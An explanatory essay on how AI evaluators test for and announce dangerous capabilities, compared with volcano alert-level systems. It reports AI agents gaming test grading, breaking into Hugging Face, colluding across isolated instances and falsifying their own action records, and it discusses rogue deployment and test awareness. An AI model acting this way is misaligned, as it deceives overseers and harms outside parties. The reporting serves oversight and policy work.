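# How AI evaluators should warn about dangerous capabilities

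## What does an AI evaluator know when it finds a possible danger?

AI evaluators are people and organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, whether or not anyone uses them that way. They mainly test whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems skilfully, or carry out long sequences of actions with little human oversight. Some evaluators work for the companies that build the models, and others for governments or independent research bodies. Their results inform decisions about whether a developer should release a model and what safeguards the model needs.

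Tests rarely give an evaluator proof of danger. More often, they show that a model scored higher than its predecessor, or that people who used the model in a small experiment did somewhat better than people who did not. The evaluator must then decide whether to tell anyone and how to word the message. Volcanologists and weather forecasters have faced such decisions for much longer. To decide what it can responsibly announce, an AI evaluator first needs to know what its tests can establish.

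### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams see a new model first. Frontier AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An internal team can also study versions of the model without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, and ask colleagues how they trained the model. It usually knows less about the people who might misuse the model, because much of that information is secret.

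Government institutes can draw on such information. The UK's AI Security Institute has built up its testing team since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists national security expertise among the things a state evaluator can add. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings. A 2026 executive order added a classified assessment of cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026),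 the order asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with any model above a secret threshold before selected partners receive it.

This early access to models depends largely on cooperation, which politics can interrupt. In October 2026 the Trump administration dropped a request that American developers withhold new models from the British institute until release, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its pre-release access, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

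Independent evaluators see only what companies agree to show them, though that can be a lot. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which has run pilot risk assessments with several large developers and gives technical help to the European AI Office. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, the raw text of the models' reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. Any company could redact its own information or quietly withdraw.

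### The steps of an evaluation

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the evaluation of an existing model into four steps. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds. Anyone who wants to warn the public must also infer from the result how likely real harm is. Each step depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

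A threat model lists the possible harms and the routes that lead to them. Evaluators use it to decide what to test, so a route that nobody thought of goes untested. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators would have to find every route that malicious people could find, which is hard to guarantee when those people may work for a hostile state. Tests can also miss dangers within a single field. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, and concluded that a low score in one area is not enough to judge the model's ability in the others.

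Evaluators cannot ask a model to help cause a real catastrophe, so they use a proxy task, a harmless exercise that calls for similar skills. A model's failure on the proxy is reassuring only if anyone able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. Proxies can also cause false alarm by overstating a model's abilities. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade repairs to real software. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing repairs written by recent AI agents.

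The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best possible performance. Evaluators rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, get round its safeguards, or build scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it check and repeat its work). These methods can greatly improve the results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites the case of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw when researchers first ran a standard benchmark. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. An evaluator who stopped at the first figure would have greatly underestimated the model. Elicitation can also inflate a score if evaluators tune their methods on the tasks they later use for the test, so the UK institute keeps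 the two sets of tasks separate.

More thorough tests take longer. The institute described three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, a fuller round of one to two weeks with some manual work, and an intensive round of several weeks that can include trials with human participants. It runs the slower tiers when the quicker ones find something concerning, and it has low confidence that the quick tests bring out a model's most advanced capabilities. An evaluator may therefore have only the weakest evidence when the release date arrives.

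The evaluator then compares the result with a threshold, a level of capability that should prompt action. Developers publish their own thresholds, and the UK institute says it aims to define in advance which test results would count as crossing one. The comparison is uncertain because the score is an estimate with a margin of error and the threshold is a judgement about how much capability is too much. It also needs a baseline, such as how well people do without the model, which depends on their expertise, time, motivation and whether they can search the internet.

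The longest step in the reasoning is from a test result to real harm. A person who completes a laboratory exercise with a model's help has not obtained materials, set up a laboratory or escaped detection, and may have no wish to hurt anyone. A trial could also understate the danger, because a determined group could spend months learning to use a model that trial participants had for a few weeks.

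### Presence, absence and risk

These assumptions matter more when a model fails a test of a dangerous capability than when it passes. If a model completes a task, the evaluator knows it can do at least that much, but if it fails, the task may be beyond it or the evaluator may have used poor prompts, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one.

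Tests can show that a capability is absent, but only rarely. To judge the risk of misuse, an evaluator needs to know what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything the model could ever do. If a skilled team spends several weeks with an unsafeguarded model and can't get it to do something dangerous, that is fair evidence that an amateur using the public version would also fail. It is much weaker evidence about a state laboratory, and it becomes weaker still when someone publishes a better elicitation method or when attackers can download the model and modify it themselves. Recent models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, so a reassuring result may not show how a model would act elsewhere.

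The public also wants to know about a model's propensity and risk, as well as its capability. Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody steers it towards a particular act. For example, a model may be able to disable its monitoring but never try. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. It depends on capability, propensity and the model's circumstances, including who can reach it, what they intend, which safeguards they meet and what they could already do without it. A model has the same capability whether people use it through a monitored service or download it freely, but the risk differs. METR drew a similar distinction in its 2026 assessment by asking separately about means, motive and opportunity. It judged that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission,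 but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

### An example: 40 people with a model and 40 without

Many of the most important findings concern uplift, or how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) sets a demanding standard for "real uplift", requiring the AI system to give an untrained person enough practical skill to perform a complex technical task competently. Even a positive result from an uplift study is uncertain, because the evaluator is comparing two groups of people, which can differ by chance.

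Suppose an evaluator recruits 80 novices to attempt a harmless stand-in task and gives 40 of them, chosen at random, access to the model. Of the 40 with access, 12 succeed (30%), compared with 6 of the 40 without it (15%), a difference of 15 percentage points. The standard error of this difference, a measure of how far chance would typically move it, is √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/40), or about 9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −3 to +33 points. If the evaluator repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

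A real trial had the same problem with almost twice as many people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through a series of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people who had leading AI models and the internet completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the data were consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. But participants with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and an analysis that pooled all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

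Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. That seems fair, since the trial is evidence against a very large effect, but it does not show that there was no effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. Righetti cautioned that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect in the real world.

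The fictional evaluator can report the counts and the interval, and can add that the evidence leans towards uplift, since a model that made no difference would produce a gap this large in its favour only about one time in eleven. It should not say that the model doubles a novice's chances, although 12 is twice 6, because the data are compatible with ratios from about 0.8 to 4.8. It also should not say that the model gives no uplift just because the interval includes zero. The interval also includes 30 points, and a true difference of 30 fits the results about as well as a true difference of zero. The central estimate of 15 points is not trivial either, as Righetti gave 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that would help clarify what governments should do about biological risk.

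A bigger trial would help. If the true rise were from 15% to 30%, the evaluator would have a little better than a one in three chance of detecting it with 40 people in each group, and roughly a four in five chance with about 120. But the trial in biology took weeks to run and much longer to prepare, and Righetti notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. Even a precise result would be about the stand-in task, so all the doubts about proxies would remain.

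The evaluator may have to speak before it has that answer. A warning is an evaluator's statement that a danger may exist, made so that others can act. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that was not present, and a miss is a failure to warn about one that was. It takes time and further testing to find out which occurred. A warning is not a false alarm just because people acted on it and prevented the harm. False reassurance is a statement that there is little or no danger, made without the evidence to support it. An evaluator that called its model safe after the trial of 80 novices would be giving false reassurance, even if a later trial found no uplift.

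## How are dangerous-capability findings announced today?

An evaluator can report an uncertain finding through several channels, but there is no common procedure for announcing it. Most findings reach the public through the developer, which publishes them when it releases a model. Government institutes publish some of their own results, and since June 2026 a panel of independent scientists has been able to send formal warnings to the European Commission. Outside evaluators such as METR publish on terms they have agreed with the developer.

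### What developers announce

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a policy in which they name the capabilities they consider dangerous, set a threshold for each, and describe the safeguards they will add when a model crosses one. Executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, usually with advice from an internal safety group. The public normally finds out on release day from the system card, a long document about the model's test results and safeguards.

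In some of the best-known decisions under these frameworks, companies added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy at the time required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. It tightened security against theft of the model and added filters aimed at weapons-related requests. It said it might relax these protections if later testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

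OpenAI took a similar approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it gave its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary "High" rating for cybersecurity.

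Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" on its tests that a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for one kind of cyber capability in 2025, Google judged that the model was still below the dangerous level, but planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The alert threshold is a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that changes an alert level or requires the evaluator to notify someone.

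A precautionary rule suits the evidence that evaluators usually have. If a company waited for proof that a novice could make a weapon with its model, it might wait through several releases, since even a trial with 153 participants was consistent with a wide range of effects. But outsiders can't learn much about the evidence from the resulting rating, because a model might receive the same one whether it plainly helped novices in a trial or the company just couldn't rule out that it would. Readers have to check the system card to find out which applies.

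By late 2026, developers were also using graded access to respond to dangerous cyber capabilities. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced three access tiers for security professionals who pass its checks, who then face fewer of the filters that block cyber-related requests. The company still decides which tier each customer gets. European campaigners object more generally to relying so heavily on companies' word. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties under EU law rest on developers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results.

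### What government institutes can do

The UK's AI Security Institute decides for itself what to publish about a model. It can brief ministers and the country's cybersecurity agency, and it writes for the public on its website. But it is not a regulator, so it can't block a release or make a company disclose a finding, and no one has to act when it announces that a model is dangerous. A company that disliked the institute's conclusions could also refuse it access to the next model.

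Less is public about the American arrangements. According to *U.S. to evaluate upcoming models*, the administration did not disclose the terms of its testing agreements with developers or what it would do about a bad result. NIST has published some work from the testing centre, which it now lists as CAISSI, including a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 2027 and material about GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

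### The EU's qualified alert

The European Union has the most formal procedure, called a qualified alert. A scientific panel sends a reasoned warning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

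An alert must identify a contact at the company, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons for issuing it. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative. The Act does not require the panel to estimate a probability, grade the severity of the danger or state how confident it is.

The voting rule is harder to satisfy than the legal test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members and requires at least a simple majority of them to support an alert, which means 31 people when all seats are filled. Requesting information takes less support. If a third of the panel agrees (20 members when it is full), a member leading one of its tasks can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer.

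The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and decide whether to use its powers. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it, so the wait could be longer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or ask the company to take measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. If the Office decides against action, it closes the alert.

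The panel can also correct, modify or withdraw an alert through a secure online system. This is valuable because people may be more willing to warn early if they can take back a mistake. But the regulation does not specify what evidence should lead to a withdrawal or expressly require anyone to publish an alert. The panel's opinions and recommendations are normally public, with exceptions for trade secrets and the Union's strategic interests, but alerts are not named in the list of documents to be published.

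The Commission expected to rely on qualified alerts during the year before it gained full powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, with two months of that year left (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

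So far the panel has mostly advised. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about AI systems that had escaped human control and the growing difficulty of monitoring them. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November it met in person for the first time and discussed where to begin its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports all this but doesn't mention a qualified alert. There is no public sign that the panel has issued one, though it could have done so confidentially.

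### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent warning about a model's capabilities in 2026 came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Carvão (2026) reports in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* that the project included $100 million in credits for using the model, and describes the restricted launch as a departure from how companies had released such models before.

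Anthropic said Claude Mythos's abilities were strong enough that the software industry needed time to prepare, and that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for caution. The warning was easier to believe because Anthropic was holding back a product it could have sold, although a dramatic announcement can also be good publicity.

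Anthropic published its test results on the same day in its *System Card* (2026), which reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) compared the card to a thriller. It led with a test in which the model behaved like a ruthless executive, which has little to do with the cyber risk behind the restricted release. Anthropic corrected the card a day later and put a dated list of changes at the front, which lets readers see what has changed since they first read the warning. Among other errors, the card had attributed a different model's quotation to Mythos Preview.

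The British government's AI Security Institute then published its own account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It reported that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

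The institute worded its conclusion as a lower bound. It said the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, poorly defended business systems by itself once it had network access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the exercises had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a second exercise, which simulated industrial equipment, but the institute warned against reading much into this because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. The announcement ended with general advice for organisations, such as installing security updates, limiting who has access and keeping good logs.

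This careful wording did not produce agreement. On the news site Digit, Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether the "much-hyped" model was the threat Anthropic claimed, and accurately stressed that the institute could not determine whether it would defeat good defences. Readers can easily take "we could not determine" to mean "probably not", but the institute had no result that supported that reading. In *That Mythos moment*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood said it thought the dispute showed why governments wanted independent verification, and noted that the institute could compare Mythos with older models because it had been running the same kinds of test since 2023.

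On 13 May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company-network exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on the company network is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about one time in four. The industrial result matters more because no model had completed that exercise before in the institute's tests. Someone responsible for a hospital's computers would have had trouble working this out from the scores, and would have wanted to know whether to do anything differently in May than in April.

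Six months after the original warning, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the most specialised of its new access tiers and offered the other tiers more widely to security professionals. The public could not tell from this change whether the danger announced in April had passed or whether defenders had simply had enough time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other major case of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and many agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic marking. Some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

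OpenAI disclosed the incident later that month. METR responded by asking AI companies to keep systematic records of such misbehaviour and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI then invited METR in. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

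The break-in was much larger than people had thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how a test was marked, whereas early coverage had described them as stealing the answers. It also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious trials.

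METR called its answers preliminary and estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board they used. Because there was so much material, the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled it, and that it was less confident than it would be about a simpler incident.

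OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read came from the last week of that period. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what this scope left out, including the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR gave the company a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

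Readers who commented on the web version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought these terms were too restrictive. They objected to the short period covered and the small team, and one argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their first data proved inadequate. METR took no payment for the work, although OpenAI supplied computing credits worth roughly $400,000. The criticism about dependence is still fair, and METR partly conceded it. It wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting and editing choices, but that it stood by its conclusions. One reader suggested requiring outside investigation by law whenever an incident passes a preset level of severity.

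METR's findings changed slightly in press coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gave the same number of agents as METR but reported that they had attacked over six days. METR's account has the attack starting on 11 July and winding down on 12 July; six days is about the length of the period METR studied.

Officials responded quickly to the report. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, published its assessment, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable systems. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either, which is a good model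 for avoiding both false alarm and false reassurance. A day later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, then stressed to a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). President Trump was less receptive to such warnings in general, and had dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence as a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

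The European Commission used its powers without waiting for a qualified alert. By mid-October the AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI, and to Anthropic about a separate incident in which one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover this sort of testing. Release-day announcements can miss such testing too. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a developer that announces its findings in system cards on release day would have had no occasion to announce anything about it.

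### No common scale and no way to stand down

These warnings are hard to compare. ASL-3 described a set of protections, "High" describes a level of capability, and Google's alert threshold marks when a model is approaching such a level. The British institute reports scores and explains them in prose. The EU's panel either issues an alert or doesn't. A hospital or bank that heard from all of them in the same month would have no published way to tell which warning was the most serious, or whether two were about the same danger. Developers and governments have not agreed on alert levels, which are steps on a published scale that sum up the current state of concern.

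They also have no shared rule for a stand-down, which means lowering or withdrawing a warning and giving reasons. Anthropic left itself room to relax the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4, and the EU's panel can withdraw an alert, but neither arrangement came with a public test for when the danger is over. A closed alert in the EU system does not show whether the danger is over either, because the AI Office must close an alert whenever it decides not to use its formal powers. It would close one if the panel had made a mistake, and also if the danger was real but the developer had already agreed to fix it.

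## How do volcano observatories set alert levels?

Volcanologists have used alert levels for about four decades to tell officials and the public what a volcano is doing. The American system is good to study because the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal science agency responsible for volcano warnings, uses one scale across the country. Researchers have also interviewed the scientists who set the levels and the people who have to act on them.

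### The American scale

USGS has four alert levels for people on the ground and four colour codes for aviation. It gives a volcano one of each, and the two usually rise and fall together. The definitions summarised below come from *U.S. Geological Survey’s Alert-Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006), and the agency still uses them.

| Ground level | Usual colour | Meaning of the ground level |
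|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | The volcano is in its typical state and is not erupting. |
| Advisory | Yellow | Unrest is above the known background level, or has dropped a long way but could increase again. |
| Watch | Orange | Unrest is high or growing and an eruption has become more likely, at an uncertain time; or an eruption is under way but poses limited hazards. |
| Warning | Red | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected. |

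USGS assigns its lowest alert level, Normal, only to volcanoes with instruments on the ground, because without them it can't confirm that a quiet-looking volcano really is quiet. According to the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*, a volcano without enough instruments is "Unassigned". If someone sees it erupting, or a satellite or distant sensor detects activity, the observatory gives it a level, and afterwards it returns to Unassigned without passing through Normal. This helps keep the public from mistaking a lack of data for evidence that a volcano is quiet.

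The aviation colours are defined slightly differently from the ground levels because the main danger to aircraft is volcanic ash, which can stop jet engines. Orange can mean an eruption with little or no ash, while Red means a volcano is releasing a significant amount or probably soon will. The two ratings can differ in severity when an eruption is much more dangerous to people on the ground than to aircraft, or the reverse. If an eruption sends lava into a town but produces little ash, USGS might set the ground level at Warning and the colour at Orange. For a huge ash cloud that stays away from inhabited areas, it might choose Watch and Red. With a single scale, it would have to exaggerate the danger to one group or play down the danger to the other.

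The colour code dates from a near-disaster in Alaska. In December 1989, during an eruption of Redoubt Volcano, a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines and fell about 4 km before the crew restarted them, only 1 km above the nearby peaks. The scientist in charge of the Alaska observatory proposed a four-colour code to about 30 specialists at a staff meeting. They expanded it into a six-by-six grid to cover everyone's concerns, but returned to the four colours after the meeting. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, later made the code a world standard.

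### Who decides, and what happens next

The scientist in charge of each observatory decides when to change a level, usually after the staff have reached a consensus. Staff then telephone the most important agencies in an agreed order, which gives officials a chance to ask why the level has changed, before emailing a written notice to everyone on the observatory's lists (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018, *Volcano alert level systems*). According to USGS's *Alert Level System*, a change in the alert level for ground hazards requires a Volcano Activity Notice, and a change in the aviation colour code requires a separate notice for aviation. The notices describe the activity and its likely hazards, because USGS accepts that a word or a colour is not enough for anyone to decide what to do.

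American alert levels describe the state of the volcano and contain no instructions. Civil authorities decide whether to close a road or evacuate a town, a decision that also depends on matters outside a volcanologist's expertise, such as where people would go. Japan's levels, by contrast, specify the areas of danger and the extent of any evacuation, and on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, the level assigned to a zone determines who may enter it.

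### One national scale or several local ones?

Before 2006, American observatories used three systems that they developed for their own volcanoes. Carina Fearnley, a researcher at University College London, studied the change to a national standard by visiting all five USGS observatories between 2007 and 2009. The research included 93 interviews with scientists and with people who relied on their warnings, such as emergency managers, park managers, aviation officials and journalists.

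Fearnley (2011), in *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, concluded from the interviews that wider social and environmental risks played a key role in scientists' choice of level, alongside instrument readings, and that observatories applied the common standard in different ways. A change of level counts as a formal warning under the Stafford Act, a federal disaster statute, and several users told Fearnley that this discouraged observatories from issuing one until they were more certain. The worry about legal consequences is reasonable, as later eruptions at Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand led to court cases.

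The people who received the warnings would have preferred an early message, even if it was uncertain. One Forest Service employee complained that when a volcano in the Cascades became active in 2004, scientists and state officials debated the wording of a short statement while others waited to hear simply that something had changed. Telephone calls helped because they were not official warnings, so scientists could speak more freely about what they didn't know.

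Scientists and users also understood the levels differently. Scientists meant them as a summary of volcanic activity, but busy officials treated them as a measure of urgency. Fearnley and Beaven describe an Alaskan pilot who flew to Hawaii while Kilauea was at Orange. In Alaska he had learned to associate Orange with a possible ash eruption, so he expected a diversion or at least a special bulletin. He landed without trouble and later learned that Kilauea was already erupting, but with very little ash. The definition of Orange covers both a possible ash eruption and an ongoing eruption with little ash. Some interviewees also worried that people learn to ignore the colour when a volcano stays at Orange for years, as Kilauea did.

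In *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System (VALS)* (2012), Fearnley, McGuire and colleagues concluded that social, political and economic factors had driven standardisation more than the scientific needs of each region. They recommended less prescriptive levels that local users could adapt within a national policy. In a later paper, Fearnley and Beaven put more weight on regular contact between scientists and officials, through meetings, joint emergency plans and telephone calls. The interviews are good evidence of what people found useful or frustrating, but they can't show whether flexible levels would save more lives than fixed ones.

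The case for a national standard is also strong. USGS argues that it reduces confusion, and its older scales show why. An archived USGS table shows that the local code published in 2002 for Long Valley, California, used Yellow for a watch and Orange for a warning. The national system pairs Yellow with Advisory and Orange with Watch. Long Valley's Green even covered strong unrest, whereas the national Green means ordinary background activity. An official who dealt with more than one volcano would have had to remember which code applied where. USGS also chose the words Watch and Warning because emergency managers already knew them from weather forecasts.

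There is no world standard for volcano alerts on the ground. According to *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, published by the World Organization of Volcano Observatories (WOVO), volcanoes behave too differently, and countries differ too much in how well they can monitor them, for one standard to work. Populations also have different needs and languages, and colours don't mean the same thing everywhere. Aviation could agree on one code because pilots who cross several countries in a day need the same word for the same danger in each, and because ash harms engines in the same way wherever it comes from.

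The Italian volcanologist Paolo Papale raises a more basic objection in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*. He argues that alert levels imply an ability to predict eruptions that scientists don't have. He would replace the levels with probabilities and have scientists leave social and political considerations entirely to officials. Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists can't keep to pure science when explaining it to people who must act on it, and that trying to is bad practice.

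Papale's proposal makes uncertainty visible, but estimating the probabilities requires data. Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues (2002), in *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera*, declined to attach a probability of eruption to each colour because nobody had recorded the warning signs before the area's earlier eruptions. They described their criteria for changing colour as guidelines only and left the final decision to the scientist in charge.

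The record of alert levels gives some support to Papale's doubts. Fearnley and Beaven cite a study by Winson and colleagues of the warnings that observatories worldwide issued before larger eruptions between 1990 and 2013. Only about 30% accurately reflected the hazard. *A volcanic activity alert-level system for aviation* (Guffanti and Miller, 2013) reports that the Alaska observatory raised 13 volcanoes above Green between 2002 and 2011, and that eight of them erupted. Raising the other five was not necessarily a mistake, because Yellow means only that a volcano is restless. Three crises from the 1980s and early 1990s show how much a warning's effect depends on how people respond to it.

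### Long Valley, 1982

Long Valley is a huge volcanic crater in eastern California, with the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes at its edge. In May 1980 four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the area, and the ground in the middle of the crater rose 25 cm. More swarms of small earthquakes followed. On 25 May 1982, according to the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard.

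A notice was the lowest of the three levels USGS then used for all geological hazards. Under USGS's 1977 definition, it meant the evidence was too weak to suggest that a dangerous event was imminent or to show when one might happen. The next level up, a watch, was for a potentially catastrophic event that might come within months or years.

Residents first heard about the plan from a newspaper headline. According to *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022), a Los Angeles Times opinion article by Todd Balf, tourism collapsed and dozens of businesses reportedly closed. Estate agents claimed that sales had fallen by as much as half, and about 40% of the population was said to have left over the next two years. These are local claims rather than official statistics, and they don't separate the effect of the notice from the effects of the earthquakes or the national recession.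 Residents were also angry. Scientists found threatening messages in their cars, and an estate agent told David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody might put a bomb in his car.

The notice was not a false alarm, even though the volcano did not erupt, because USGS had reported a potential hazard and had not predicted an eruption. Hill (2002) wrote in *A Color Code for Communicating Volcanic Hazard Information* that the episodes of unrest since 1980 all appeared to involve molten rock rising to as little as 3 or 4 km below the surface. According to USGS's *History of Volcanism in the Long Valley Region*, the nearby volcanic chain has had about 20 small eruptions in the past 5,000 years, or one every 250 years on average. The danger was present, but most people judged the warning by whether the volcano erupted.

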